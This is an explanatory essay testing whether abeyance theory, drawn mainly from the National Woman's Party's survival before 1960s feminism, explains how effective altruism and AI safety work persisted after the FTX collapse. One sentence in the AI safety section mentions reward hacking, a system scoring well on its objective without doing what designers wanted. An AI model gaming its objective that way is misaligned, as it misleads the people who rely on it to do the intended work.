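# Abeyance theory and the survival of AI safety work after the FTX collapse

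## What is abeyance, and why has it been applied to effective altruism?

In the sociology of social movements, abeyance is a holding pattern in which a movement survives a hostile period at a much lower level of activity. The sociologist Verta Taylor set out the theory in 1989 to explain how a movement can shrink to a small core and still help a larger one begin years later. In 2025, a member of the effective altruism movement posted extracts from her article online and noted the similarity to his own movement. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It lost its richest backer and much of its reputation in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. By then, EA had close ties to AI safety work, which covers research, policy and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. If EA went into abeyance after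 the collapse, its core may have sustained that work through the hostile period. But AI safety may have been growing anyway, without needing that support.

### Movements, mobilization and abeyance

A social movement is a sustained effort by many people to change something about society, mostly from outside the institutions that hold power. EBSCO's *Four Stages of Social Movements* distinguishes movements from parties and interest groups, which are stable bodies with regular access to political elites, and from fads, which are unorganized and short-lived. Mobilization is the process of turning sympathy for a movement into collective action, such as joining, giving money, marching and lobbying. It takes time and resources, and it rises and falls over time.

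Abeyance describes how a movement can survive between waves. Taylor and Crossley (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Abeyance*, point out that pockets of activity may remain when a movement declines, and that these can start a new cycle, either of the same movement or of a new one. Taylor's original case was the American women's movement after the Second World War, when the National Woman's Party kept campaigning for equal rights until feminism revived in the 1960s.

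Taylor and Crossley name three things that a movement in abeyance can pass on: its activist networks, its repertoire of aims and tactics, and its collective identity, which is the members' shared sense of who they are and what they stand for. Later activists can take up that identity as a symbol and a source of solidarity. The organization or network that preserves these things is the abeyance structure, for which Taylor listed five features. Its core consists of the funders, organizations and committed people who stay active throughout. Remobilization is the return of broad participation and public campaigning.

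By definition, a movement in abeyance still challenges authorities in some way, so mere institutional survival (an office, a bank account, a mailing list) is not enough. Its tactics also differ from those of a mass movement, so an absence of marches is weak evidence that the movement has ended.

### Effective altruism and AI safety

A small group of philosophers and charity workers at Oxford University coined the term "effective altruism" (EA) in 2011. William MacAskill, the philosopher who led the group, later defined EA as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the findings to improve the world (reproduced in *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism*, 2022). EA is therefore both a research field and a social movement.

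Effective altruism is an unusual movement, with a good deal of money and few crowds. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published a few weeks before FTX collapsed, named MacAskill, his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, among the early figures. It also named Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, backed Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked grantmaker, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The magazine described these people as sharing a social and professional class and a technocratic outlook.

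EA's best-known early work was in global health, including malaria nets, deworming and cash transfers. Effective altruists came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Most of them already believed that a person's place of birth should not affect how much their welfare counts, and longtermists apply the same rule to the date of birth. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, even a small cut in the probability of human extinction looks enormously valuable, and advanced AI is one possible cause of extinction. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, consider this argument a rhetorical device that lets technology billionaires fund pet projects in the name of rigour. They note that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the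 Against Malaria Foundation.

Before the collapse, AI was one of EA's main causes, but global health received more money. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* reproduces a breakdown of EA giving by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Todd put global health at 44 percent, farm animal welfare at 13 percent, and AI and biosecurity at 10 percent each.

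AI safety did not begin with EA. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people as a threat to human existence. Some of that writing is older than the term "effective altruism". In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. EA then influenced the field heavily by treating the reduction of existential risk as a moral priority.

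According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), critics charged that AI safety's close ties to EA, longtermism and the rationalist community (a neighbouring network that grew up around internet blogs) bred ideological sameness and shut out other voices. The field has since widened to include technical AI governance and system safety. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes, followed the community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and thought the group had a disproportionate influence on policy for its size. Critics see these traits as insularity. They are also roughly what one would expect in an abeyance structure, though a network can be close-knit without ever having been in abeyance.

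One example of the overlap is the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that builds the EA community. The team runs the movement's main conferences, EA Global and EAGx. It also runs the Summit on Existential Security for senior people in AI safety, according to the Centre's job notice, *CEA is hiring for a chief of staff events team*.

Individuals, however, have been moving from the EA label to the AI safety label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reported that some people had come to regard EA as a legacy movement that would fade while the AI safety movement rose. He disagreed, and wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a world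 with artificial general intelligence. The relabelling makes measurement awkward, because a researcher who drops the EA label but keeps the same job reduces the size of EA without reducing the size of AI safety.

### The FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planning to work on animal welfare when he met MacAskill. MacAskill suggested "earning to give" instead, which means making as much money as possible to donate it. According to Táíwò and Stein, Bankman-Fried followed that advice by trading securities, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and then started FTX. The exchange became the second largest in the world.

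In May 2022, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it. Much of this wealth existed only on paper. When Bankman-Fried was asked that October whether he had set up an endowment, he said he was not liquid enough for one to make sense. His charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, had opened in February 2022 and paid out over $190 million before it closed, much of it for longtermist work, including work on AI.

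FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's fortune fell to almost nothing. The Future Fund's staff, including MacAskill, resigned because they feared the company had deceived people. Bankman-Fried then made matters worse for his former allies by telling the news site Vox, in messages quoted by Inside Philanthropy, that talk of ethics was a "dumb game" people play so that others will like them.

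Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while he moved billions of dollars of it for his own use, and he falsified records to hide the transfers. In November 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted him on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). The appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon.

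The damage to EA went well beyond the lost grants. Bankman-Fried had followed the movement's career advice, which he got from its best-known thinker, and had become its most famous success. Many outsiders asked, reasonably, whether that advice had contributed to his crime.

### Who made the comparison

The link between effective altruism and Taylor's theory comes from a short EA Forum post, *An extremely brief history of the National Woman’s Party* (OllieBase, March 5, 2025). OllieBase wrote that he had been looking for movements that went through "winters" and then revived. He found and liked Taylor's article, and thought some of its passages had "frankly eery analogies with EA". He posted during the forum's Draft Amnesty Week, when users share unfinished work, and warned that he had no formal background in sociology.

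The post consists almost entirely of quotations about press attacks on feminists after the war, the party's shrinking membership and its leaders' preference for a small elite, members' complaints about undemocratic control, and the role of veteran feminists in the 1960s revival. OllieBase offers the comparison only as a suggestion. He doesn't say which analogies he found eerie or test any of Taylor's conditions against facts about EA.

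In Taylor's terms, its author belonged to the movement's core. *Ollie Base*, a Centre for Effective Altruism staff page from about that time, lists him as chief of staff of the events team and mentions an earlier job at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on safeguarding the long-term future. His position gave him a good view of the movement and an obvious reason to like a theory in which the few who stay loyal turn out to have mattered.

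Nobody appears to have published a fuller application of abeyance theory to EA. Effective altruists had worried about the death of their movement for years before FTX collapsed. The EA Forum's *Movement collapse* topic page lists posts on the subject from well before then, as well as *Ways in which EA could fail*, which dates from October 24, 2022, less than three weeks before the bankruptcy. None of the listed titles mentions abeyance, and OllieBase's post is not on the list.

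The closest thing to a rival account came two months after his. In *5 historical case studies for an EA in decline* (2025), the forum user JWS chose five cases after looking for movements that had started among an intellectual elite, gained influence by persuasion, suffered a largely self-inflicted scandal and then retreated.

| Movement | Crisis | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| New Atheism | A bitter dispute over sexual harassment, from 2011 | Supporters split between rival political camps, and the movement dissolved |
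| Saint-Simonianism (France) | A leadership split in 1831, then arrests for offending public morality | It withered away |
| Technocracy Movement (North America) | A disastrous public address by its leader, Howard Scott, in 1933 | It splintered after 1936 and survives in little more than name |
| Moral Re-Armament | Its founder, Frank Buchman, thanked heaven for Hitler in a 1936 interview | It declined slowly, leaving a small successor body |
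| Early Quakers | James Nayler rode into Bristol in 1656 in imitation of Christ | Leaders imposed stricter discipline, and the movement recovered and grew |

Only the Quakers recovered, and JWS considered them the poorest match for EA. JWS forecast "gradual evaporation", in which EA's institutions last for some time, but people stop describing their work in EA terms, and money and influence drift to other groups.

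Five cases are too few to support much of a forecast. JWS, who disclaims expertise in history, gathered them from memory, internet searches and a language model's suggestions. A bigger problem is that JWS selected only movements that went into retreat after a scandal, so one recovery in five is not the survival rate for all movements that have scandals. A commenter added that most movements disappear within a century with or without a scandal, and that a quick list of other old movements showed a similar survival rate.

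JWS also assumed that EA was in decline, and said so in the post. A commenter called Ollie, evidently OllieBase himself, found it hard to reconcile this with EA Global London 2025 being on course to be the largest EA conference ever. His objection also poses a problem for his own comparison, since abeyance theory applies to EA only if the movement has shrunk.

In the comments on the post, JWS and another commenter drew a distinction that is more useful than the five cases. A movement can end because its ideas spread so widely that they no longer need a movement, or because it loses so much reputation and support that nobody carries the ideas forward. JWS thought FTX had made the second ending more likely for EA. The other commenter worried more about the first. In that scenario, AI would become such a compelling issue that talent and excitement would leave EA for an AI safety field with an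 EA flavour, which the commenter believed was already happening a little.

In abeyance, a few people preserve a movement's ideas until conditions improve, and those ideas have not spread far enough to do without the movement. For the first few years, abeyance may be impossible to tell from gradual evaporation, since in both cases the organizations persist while the membership thins and the label loses its appeal. A later revival would distinguish the two if the old core's people, money or ideas could be shown to have contributed to it.

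The comparison therefore raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether EA survived, which can be judged partly by counts of members, donations and events, and by whether people still call themselves effective altruists. The second is whether EA's core kept AI safety work alive. Evidence that EA donors paid for the work after 2022 is not enough to show this, because companies, governments or other donors might have paid for it if they had not. The two answers can differ. EA could survive intact but make little difference to AI safety, or it could fade away, as JWS expects, after passing its networks and aims to a new movement that does not use its name.

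## How did Taylor explain the survival of the American women's movement?

Taylor's case is a better test of abeyance theory than a movement still in trouble, because historians know how it ended. American women won the vote in 1920, and the National Woman's Party (NWP) spent most of the four decades before the feminist revival with few members and little success. Taylor has good evidence that the party survived, but her evidence that the survivors contributed to the revival is uneven, and some historians give much of the credit for it to women in the labour movement.

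### From social control to social change

Taylor borrowed the word "abeyance" from the sociologist Ephraim Mizruchi, whose book *Regulating Society* (1983) was about social control. Johsua (2009) explains in *Abeyance structure* that Mizruchi used the word for the ways institutions and looser groups take charge of marginal and dissident people and so preserve the social order. Dissidents who have a routine, duties and like-minded company are less likely to revolt.

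Taylor kept the process Mizruchi described, but she asked what holding dissidents did for their protest rather than for the society around them. An organization that keeps dissidents occupied also keeps them in touch with one another and in practice, so a later generation may find them still there. The two accounts are compatible, since the same party could harmlessly occupy a few hundred feminists in 1955 and still have an awkward amendment ready for Congress in 1964.

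Taylor was also arguing with other scholars of the 1960s movements. According to Johsua, she accused them of believing in an immaculate conception, in which protest arose without any earlier movement behind it. She thought that most apparent beginnings and ends of movements were turning points in a longer history.

Taylor proposed a sequence that begins when politics and public opinion turn against a mass movement that has built a following and won some influence. Its activists, especially the most committed, lose their supporters and become politically and socially marginal. They then need other uses for their skills and contacts. If routine activities offer too few openings, alternative structures may appear and give these activists a refuge.

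A beaten movement can destroy itself if its members escalate their confrontation with the authorities or drift apart. An abeyance structure guards against both by giving activists enough to do, and it preserves their network, repertoire and collective identity until conditions allow mass mobilization again.

The theory therefore applies only where there was a mass movement whose activists were left with few other places to go. People whose skills are in demand have less need of a refuge. If they find good jobs working for the same cause, their persistence may need a different explanation.

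### The party and its numbers

Alice Paul, the NWP's leader, had learned the value of marches, civil disobedience and hunger strikes from the British suffrage campaign. Her wing of the American movement was always the smaller one. According to *From Suffrage to Women's Liberation*, a history by the political scientist Jo Freeman, about 95 percent of suffragists belonged to groups affiliated with the National American Woman Suffrage Association, which disbanded after women won the vote. The NWP instead reorganized around a single aim, an Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) to the Constitution that would end legal discrimination against women.

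The Equal Rights Amendment (ERA) split the women's movement for nearly fifty years. It would have abolished protective labour laws that many women reformers had fought hard for, which limited women's working hours and kept them out of night work and some occupations. The US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau opposed the ERA, as did almost every other women's organization. In Law and History Review's *Dr. Rebecca DeWolf Discusses Gendered Citizenship*, DeWolf objects to treating this as a quarrel among women, since male officials, politicians and intellectuals took part in it up to the early 1960s.

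After the Second World War, the press turned against feminists in general. The most influential attack was *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex* (1947), in which Ferdinand Lundberg and Marynia Farnham described feminists as severe neurotics and blamed them for the country's problems. Taylor reported that only the NWP kept calling itself feminist.

Freeman (1991) explains in *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* that Congress was hostile in a less obvious way. In 1946 the Senate voted for the ERA by 38 to 35, well short of the two-thirds needed for a constitutional amendment. In 1950 Senator Carl Hayden of Arizona added a rider preserving every special benefit and exemption that the law gave to women, which defeated the amendment's purpose. Senators who had never cared much for the ERA could now vote for both, and the Senate passed them together by 63 to 19 that year and by 73 to 11 in 1953. The chairman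 of the House Judiciary Committee held no hearings on the ERA until 1971. The party's lobbyists still visited Congress every year and collected endorsements from well over two-thirds of both houses.

Taylor put the party's membership at 60,000 in the last years of the suffrage campaign, though a history republished by Brewminate gives 50,000. By 1945 the party had about 4,000 general members, and by 1952 only 1,400, a loss of almost 98 percent on Taylor's figures. About 56,000 of the 58,600 losses came before 1945, when Taylor's hostile period begins, so most of the decline happened after the suffrage movement succeeded and before the postwar backlash.

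During the hostile period, the party's general membership fell by 65 percent in seven years, or about 14 percent a year. Active membership fell faster, though one might expect abeyance to drive away casual supporters before devoted ones. It dropped from 627 in 1947 to 200 in 1952, a loss of 68 percent in five years, or about 20 percent a year. At that rate, the party would have had about 13 active members left by 1964. Some left because of an internal fight in 1947, so the figures do not measure public hostility alone, but they suggest that a core of active members will not last indefinitely without recruits.

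The National Woman's Party's membership was also a poor guide to its influence. The Republicans endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment in their 1940 platform, and the Democrats did so in 1944. The amendment won a majority in the Senate in 1946, when the Woman's Party had perhaps a fifteenth of its old membership.

### The five features

Taylor argued that an organization's ability to sustain a movement in abeyance depends on temporality, commitment, exclusiveness, centralization and culture. Her evidence came from the National Woman's Party, which survived. The case illustrates these five features, but it doesn't show that organizations without them would have collapsed.

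Temporality is how long an organization keeps the same people. In abeyance, a small group that stays for decades is more useful than a larger one, because constant turnover would destabilize the organization. In *Survival in the Doldrums* (1987), a book on the same period, Rupp and Taylor studied women who saw themselves as heirs of the suffrage campaign, many of whom had taken part in it. These veterans had decades of lobbying experience, but they were getting old. Freeman describes ageing members who refused to hand leadership of the struggle to anyone else, even when the party could no longer publish its journal, *Equal Rights*. According to *Political Generations, Micro-Cohorts, and the Transformation of Social Movements*, each cohort of activists keeps a consistent collective identity over time, and movements change partly as new cohorts replace old ones. Without recruits, the NWP could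 therefore preserve its outlook but had little chance of revising it.

Members also need a reason to stay once the rewards have gone. Taylor used "commitment" to mean an attachment to the group's beliefs, aims and tactics strong enough to stop people from taking their talents elsewhere. She wrote that NWP members' commitment brought them "a degree of alienation, marginality, and isolation." Commitment can also make a compromise harder to reach. Early drafts of the ERA exempted the protective labour laws, until Paul decided that any exemption would become a universal one. The Hayden rider later suggested that she was right. Although her opponents had not trusted the exemptions either, the failure to compromise led the party to spend decades fighting women who agreed with it that employers treated women unfairly.

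Exclusiveness means restricting membership to a small, like-minded elite. Such a group can keep an organization going without a mass base, and its members can agree on what to do with less effort. Taylor quotes one NWP member who called the party an "elect body" and said no mass appeal would bring in the right type of woman. Rupp and Taylor describe the supportive community around the ERA as mostly white and middle- or upper-class. A group like that has trouble recruiting outside its own circle, but some members wanted to try. In 1947 and again in 1953, the party fought over whether to expand. Both times it lost members, and the leaders kept it small.

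The leaders could do this because they hardly depended on the membership. In Taylor's account, centralization provides stability, coordination and technical expertise. It suited an organization that worked from a house on Capitol Hill and lived on legacies and gifts from wealthy benefactors. The main benefactor, Alva Belmont, had bought the party its first mansion there. A letter that circulated in 1947 accused Paul of regarding herself and her circle as "an elite with superabundant intellect and talents" and everyone else as common folk. EBSCO also describes her leadership as autocratic. *From Suffrage to Women's Liberation* adds that the party's two big disputes involved purges and lawsuits, and that in the 1920s Paul stifled discussion of birth control and of the disenfranchisement of Black women. In the 1950s she blocked an attempt to attract members by taking up patriotic causes. The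 party lost members and allies because of her control, but that control also kept the ERA from becoming one of many goals on another group's agenda.

Culture, the last feature, covers the shared ideas that give meaning to people who reject the established order and stay in a marginal group. The NWP's members believed in absolute legal equality when most reformers, including most women reformers, thought the sexes differed too much for it. They had friends who shared this belief and a heroic past in which they had been right. This helped them put up with ridicule, including from Eleanor Roosevelt, who thought the party "a perfectly useless organization." But it did much less to reach outsiders, and by the 1960s few founders of the new feminist movement had heard of the NWP.

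### What the party passed on

That last fact fits poorly with Taylor's theory that the core passes its networks, repertoire and identity to the next mobilization. Taylor nevertheless had evidence for all three, and it was strongest for the repertoire.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. The administration's bill had covered race and some other grounds, but not sex. On February 8, 1964, Howard Smith of Virginia, a determined opponent of civil rights laws, moved to add the word "sex". Congressmen joked about it for several hours and then passed the amendment 168 to 133. The popular explanation is that Smith was trying to wreck the bill.

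Freeman thinks this unlikely. Many of the southern opponents had already given up and gone home, and 301 members voted, more than in any other counted vote that Saturday. The House also rejected other amendments that might have cluttered the bill, including proposals to add "sex" elsewhere. More importantly, Smith had supported the ERA for over twenty years and made his proposal at the NWP's request. *How the Most Important U.S. Civil Rights Law Came to Include Women* (Fredrickson 2019) also credits the NWP.

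The NWP had long asked friendly congressmen to add women to any bill that offered rights to another group. The House had accepted such amendments in 1950 and 1956, and an NWP representative had asked Smith for help in 1956. The party acted less from support for civil rights than from concern that another group would have rights that women lacked. Most of its conservative members would have preferred the government to leave employment alone.

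The party could not have passed the amendment alone. The civil rights movement had created the bill, and the coalition that voted for the word "sex" included southern Democrats, Republicans with a tradition of backing the ERA, and Democratic congresswomen, according to Alexander Street's *How and Why Was Feminist Legal Strategy Transformed, 1960-1973?*. The same project notes that labour feminists did not lobby against the amendment, which led President Lyndon Johnson to support it. But labour feminists had not asked for the amendment, and the Women's Bureau at first opposed it. The NWP's contribution is hard to replace because no other organization seems to have had the same proposal ready.

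The amendment had large effects. Within a year, a third of complaints to the new enforcement agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, concerned sex discrimination. The amendment also helped the NWP in its old dispute over protective labour laws. Draper and Diamond, who write as socialists and dislike the NWP, describe how one of its former leaders joined a 1967 lawsuit to overturn such a law in Ohio. Federal courts later struck down protective laws because they conflicted with Title VII, and these rulings removed the main reason for opposing the ERA.

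Taylor also credited NWP members with a crucial role in the President's Commission on the Status of Women, which President John F. Kennedy set up in 1961, but this claim is much harder to accept. The idea for the commission came from a bill that the party's opponents had drafted in 1947 as an alternative to the ERA. Esther Peterson, the former union lobbyist who ran Kennedy's Women's Bureau, revived the idea and promised that the commission would end the "troublesome and futile agitation" for the amendment. Kennedy created it by executive order, which kept it away from the party's lobbyists in Congress. Marguerite Rawalt, a tax lawyer and former president of the National Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs, was the only commission member who supported the ERA.

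The party did influence the commission, in that Peterson wanted to be rid of the party's amendment. An opponent's wish to silence a movement can be an important effect of that movement's survival. But Peterson's wish does not show that the NWP handed its network to a new generation, which Taylor's theory requires.

The commission succeeded in ways Peterson had not planned. Its 1963 report documented discrimination so thoroughly that it sold like a popular book, with over 83,000 copies distributed in a year. All fifty states set up their own commissions, and many of the women who served on them grew frustrated when little came of their recommendations. At a 1966 conference of commission members, the Women's Bureau refused to allow a resolution urging the government to enforce the ban on sex discrimination. In response, some attendees proposed the National Organization for Women (NOW), which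 became the leading organization of the new movement's liberal branch.

Taylor's evidence that the activist network survived is that NWP members were among NOW's founders and made up 4 of the 10 signers of its original Statement of Purpose, a large share for a party that had 200 active members in 1952. But these women may not have joined NOW because of the party. NWP members habitually joined other women's organizations to win them over to the ERA, so they also belonged to other networks. The NWP itself was at first cool towards NOW, which had a broader agenda and threatened the party's position as the country's foremost feminist organization.

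*From Suffrage to Women's Liberation* says that the party "infiltrated" NOW, as it had the Business and Professional Women's clubs, and in 1967 NOW endorsed the ERA. Some union women felt obliged to withdraw. The House passed the amendment by 352 to 15 in 1970, and the Senate followed in 1972. The old core had passed its aim on to the new movement, though most of the delegates who voted for the ERA in 1967 knew nothing of the forty-year argument about labour laws. They had learned to think about equality from the civil rights movement, and the ERA fitted what they already believed.

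Collective identity came last. During the 1970s the party's headquarters, Belmont House, hosted celebrations of women's history, visiting scholars and ERA lobbyists. Taylor described how Paul, who had caused so many quarrels, became a symbol of feminist commitment. Because these honours came after the new movement had formed, they cannot explain how it began, though they may have helped to sustain it.

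This evidence has little bearing on the movement's younger, more radical branch. At least five groups formed independently in 1967 and 1968, in Chicago, Toronto, Detroit, Seattle and Gainesville, Florida. They did not know of NOW and drew nothing from the NWP. Many of their founders came from civil rights and student organizations, where they had learned how to organize and had also learned that men in a freedom movement could still expect women to take traditional roles.

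### Labour feminists and women's clubs

The NWP's survival matters less if other large groups were also working for women, and Cobble (2009), in *Women and Politics, 1920-1970*, describes several in postwar America. By the 1940s, close to 3 million women belonged to unions and a million homemakers to union auxiliaries. Their leaders worked through the Women's Bureau with the National Council of Negro Women, the American Association of University Women, the YWCA and others. This coalition pressed for equal pay, day care and an end to unfair discrimination by race, sex and marital status during the years when feminism was supposedly dormant.

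Cobble credits the labour women's movement with achieving many of its goals in the early 1960s, including the President's Commission, the Equal Pay Act of 1963 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She also says that labour and Democratic Party activists initially founded NOW. Her case for crediting the movement with the Commission and the Equal Pay Act is stronger than Taylor's account of the Commission, because Peterson proposed the Commission and organized the lobbying for the Act. Freeman's evidence favours crediting the NWP with the word "sex" in Title VII.

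Rawalt reached the commission through the Business and Professional Women's clubs, which had endorsed the ERA in 1937 and in which the NWP had worked for years. The party may therefore deserve some credit for her influence, but the clubs had their own leaders and members, who had to agree with her first. University women and the YWCA, meanwhile, belonged to the labour feminists' coalition. The club network thus supported both sides, and it would be wrong to count it as an extension of either.

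Much of the disagreement between Taylor and Cobble is about what counts as the women's movement. Taylor traced a movement whose members called themselves feminists and wanted legal equality, and by that standard the small National Woman's Party (NWP) was nearly all that remained. If the movement includes everyone who organized to improve women's position, it had millions of members and was never in abeyance. Both definitions are defensible, but the narrower one almost guarantees that the NWP will look indispensable, because it excludes people who were doing similar work under another name.

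*womens legal status* traces both the Equal Pay Act and the sex amendment to decades of conflict over the ERA, which gives both sides some credit. This fits the record well. The NWP's opponents had first proposed a federal equal pay law in 1945 because they needed to offer something better than opposition to the ERA. NOW also needed both groups. The labour feminists had built the commissions where its founders met, and the NWP had obtained the law whose neglect angered the founders.

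A full history of both would not explain why so many women were ready to join. By the late 1960s women made up a third of the labour force, and mothers of young children were its fastest-growing part. Since the war, men had moved into teaching and social work, while women's share of professional and technical jobs had fallen by a third. *From Suffrage to Women's Liberation* argues that well-educated women in jobs beneath their abilities became the new movement's social base. The NWP played no part in creating that base. Its survival affected what the movement demanded and which laws it could use much more than whether a movement arose at all.

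### Dormant organization or host organization?

Taylor's theory does not specify where to look for a movement's survivors. Johsua points out that an abeyance structure could be the activist organization itself, reduced and dormant, or a host organization, such as a union, a company or a government institute, that takes in the activists and lets them carry on.

Johsua's example is a French Trotskyist party whose members, during the lean 1980s, put much of their effort into unions and campaigning associations that seemed more useful than the party. These hosts preserved some of the members' ideas and a shared identity, and kept groups of experienced activists ready for new campaigns. Johsua credits the combination of the party and its hosts for the party's survival and for its members' part in the protests of the 1990s. Universities can also act as hosts. *Social Movement Continuity and Abeyance*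 finds feminist activity continuing in multicultural sororities and student government.

On the first reading, a member who leaves for a union job is a loss, and commitment is valuable because it prevents such moves. On the second, her move may be how the movement survives. The NWP's headquarters, small group of loyal members and leader of several decades fit the first reading well. Its work inside the Business and Professional Women's clubs and later NOW fits the second. So does the career of Peterson, who belonged to the rival wing and moved from the unions to the Women's Bureau without giving up her aims.

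The second reading covers survivors that the first leaves out, but it is much easier to satisfy. Almost any former activist works for somebody, and a sympathetic employer is not an abeyance structure just because it pays them. Johsua's hosts also kept a group of activists together, with some of its ideas and its readiness to act. For effective altruism, the first reading points to the organizations that still carry the name, and the second to AI companies and government institutes that employ people who no longer use it. If those employees do the work because it is their job, and would do it even if the movement had never existed, their employment explains their persistence without abeyance.

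## Does abeyance theory hold for other movements?

Researchers have found small cores that outlasted hard times in several other movements, so abeyance theory explains survival fairly well. They have much less evidence that a core helps a larger mobilization begin. Some of the best-documented cores had not led to a revival when they were studied, and the revivals that did occur usually had other causes too.

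### A French party, an Indiana town and Irish suffragists

The Ligue communiste révolutionnaire (LCR), the Trotskyist party that Johsua studied, comes closest to Taylor's description. It began in 1966 as a youth organization, grew sharply during the revolt of May 1968 and benefited from the protests of the 1970s. In the 1980s most revolutionary parties declined, and their members began to doubt the revolutionary project itself. The LCR lost a large share of its members and sympathizers.

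Johsua finds all five of Taylor's features in what remained. The survivors were a small group of loyalists who had campaigned together and become friends. Strict party discipline kept the organization stable, and its premises and printing press let it stay somewhat active in the worst years. A shared rejection of capitalism gave members a reason to stay. Many of them worked in host organizations, including SUD (a group of radical trade unions), DAL (a housing campaign) and AC! (a campaign against unemployment). The political climate improved for the party with the strikes of November and December 1995, and improved further after the presidential election of 2002.

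Johsua's short account has no membership figures, so it is hard to judge how far the LCR shrank or what share of the later protesters had been members. She treats the 1995 strikes as a change in the party's surroundings and does not claim that the party caused them. She gives good evidence that the party survived and that its members took part in later protests, such as those against corporate globalization, but she doesn't establish that those protests depended on the party.

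The women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, had no such party to hold it together. Staggenborg (1998) chose the town for *Social movement communities and cycles of protest* partly because a movement should be hard to maintain where a third of the 90,000 residents were students, most of whom would soon leave. She interviewed 38 past and present activists in 1992 and 1993 and built a chronology from newspapers and feminist newsletters.

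The women's movement in Bloomington grew out of the wider protests of the late 1960s. An umbrella group, Bloomington Women's Liberation, attracted several hundred participants, and a chapter of the National Organization for Women (NOW) opened in 1972. By the mid-1970s the umbrella group, the women's centre and the newsletter had all disappeared. Activity surged again around 1980, during the national campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), then fell into what Staggenborg calls abeyance from the mid-1980s into the 1990s.

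A feminist bookshop, writers' groups, a chorus and an annual music festival kept people in touch during those years. Feminists also worked in host organizations, including the university's Office for Women's Affairs, a Planned Parenthood clinic and a shelter for abused women. Staggenborg traced some of the ways these hosts helped student activists. When a national group, the Fund for a Feminist Majority, looked for student activists in Bloomington, university staff gave it the names of students who were forming a Women's Student Union. The Fund then recruited them for its campaign against laws that required parental consent for abortion. In 1991 other students organized to support the Planned Parenthood clinic's plan to offer abortions, and the clinic trained them to escort patients past protesters.

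More than a hundred students came to some of that group's first meetings, but it was very active for only about a year. Among the hosts, Planned Parenthood was under attack from abortion opponents and avoided most political work, and the university office could do only what its dean allowed. One former leader said that "the women's movement just died" in the mid-1980s.

Bloomington's feminists survived without centralization and with heavy turnover, so a movement can evidently do without some of Taylor's five features. The NOW chapter lapsed in 1976 and dissolved in 1996, and activists revived it both times, so an organization's collapse is weak evidence that its movement has ended. But these loose networks could produce only short campaigns. Staggenborg concluded that a full revival would need another cycle of protest, a period when many movements are active at once and people move easily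 between them. If she is right, the core that sustains a movement cannot restart it alone.

In Ireland, a small core came before a mass campaign. *Networks as 'laboratories of experience'* (Beaumont, Clancy and Ryan, 2020) traces the suffrage movement to societies that began in Belfast in 1873 and Dublin in 1876, whose few members wrote petitions and met in drawing rooms. The movement claimed about 3,000 members at its height, between 1908 and 1914. The paper gives the old networks some credit for this growth, but also cites a new group of women with degrees who could not enter most professions, the example of the British campaign, the growth of trade unions and a revival in the Irish arts. Because Ireland had no earlier mass suffrage movement, the quiet decades before 1900 were a slow start rather than a period of abeyance.

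The years after Irish women first won the vote in 1918 fit the theory better. Women's groups kept campaigning for equal rights through the 1920s and 1930s in a hostile political climate. They took up several causes and formed new alliances, whereas the National Woman's Party (NWP) kept to one aim. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010) compared the NWP with the larger American suffrage association between 1910 and 1930, and also found that how organizations responded to a hostile or favourable climate depended on how they worked internally.

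### Peace groups at the end of the Cold War

Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, provide a rare count of how many groups fail, which studies of survivors cannot measure. In 1988, Colwell used a national directory to survey American peace groups, and 411 replied. When she and her colleagues followed up in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, they confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped working on peace. They presumed another 33 defunct because they could not reach them by post or telephone. The movement had therefore lost between 14 and 22 percent of these groups in four years.

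The higher figure is about 6 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, about 35 of the 411 groups would still exist after forty years, roughly the gap the NWP had to survive between the suffrage victory and the feminist revival. A movement with hundreds of groups is therefore likely to have a few very old survivors even if none of them has any special features. This weakens any argument that uses one organization's survival as evidence that particular features saved it.

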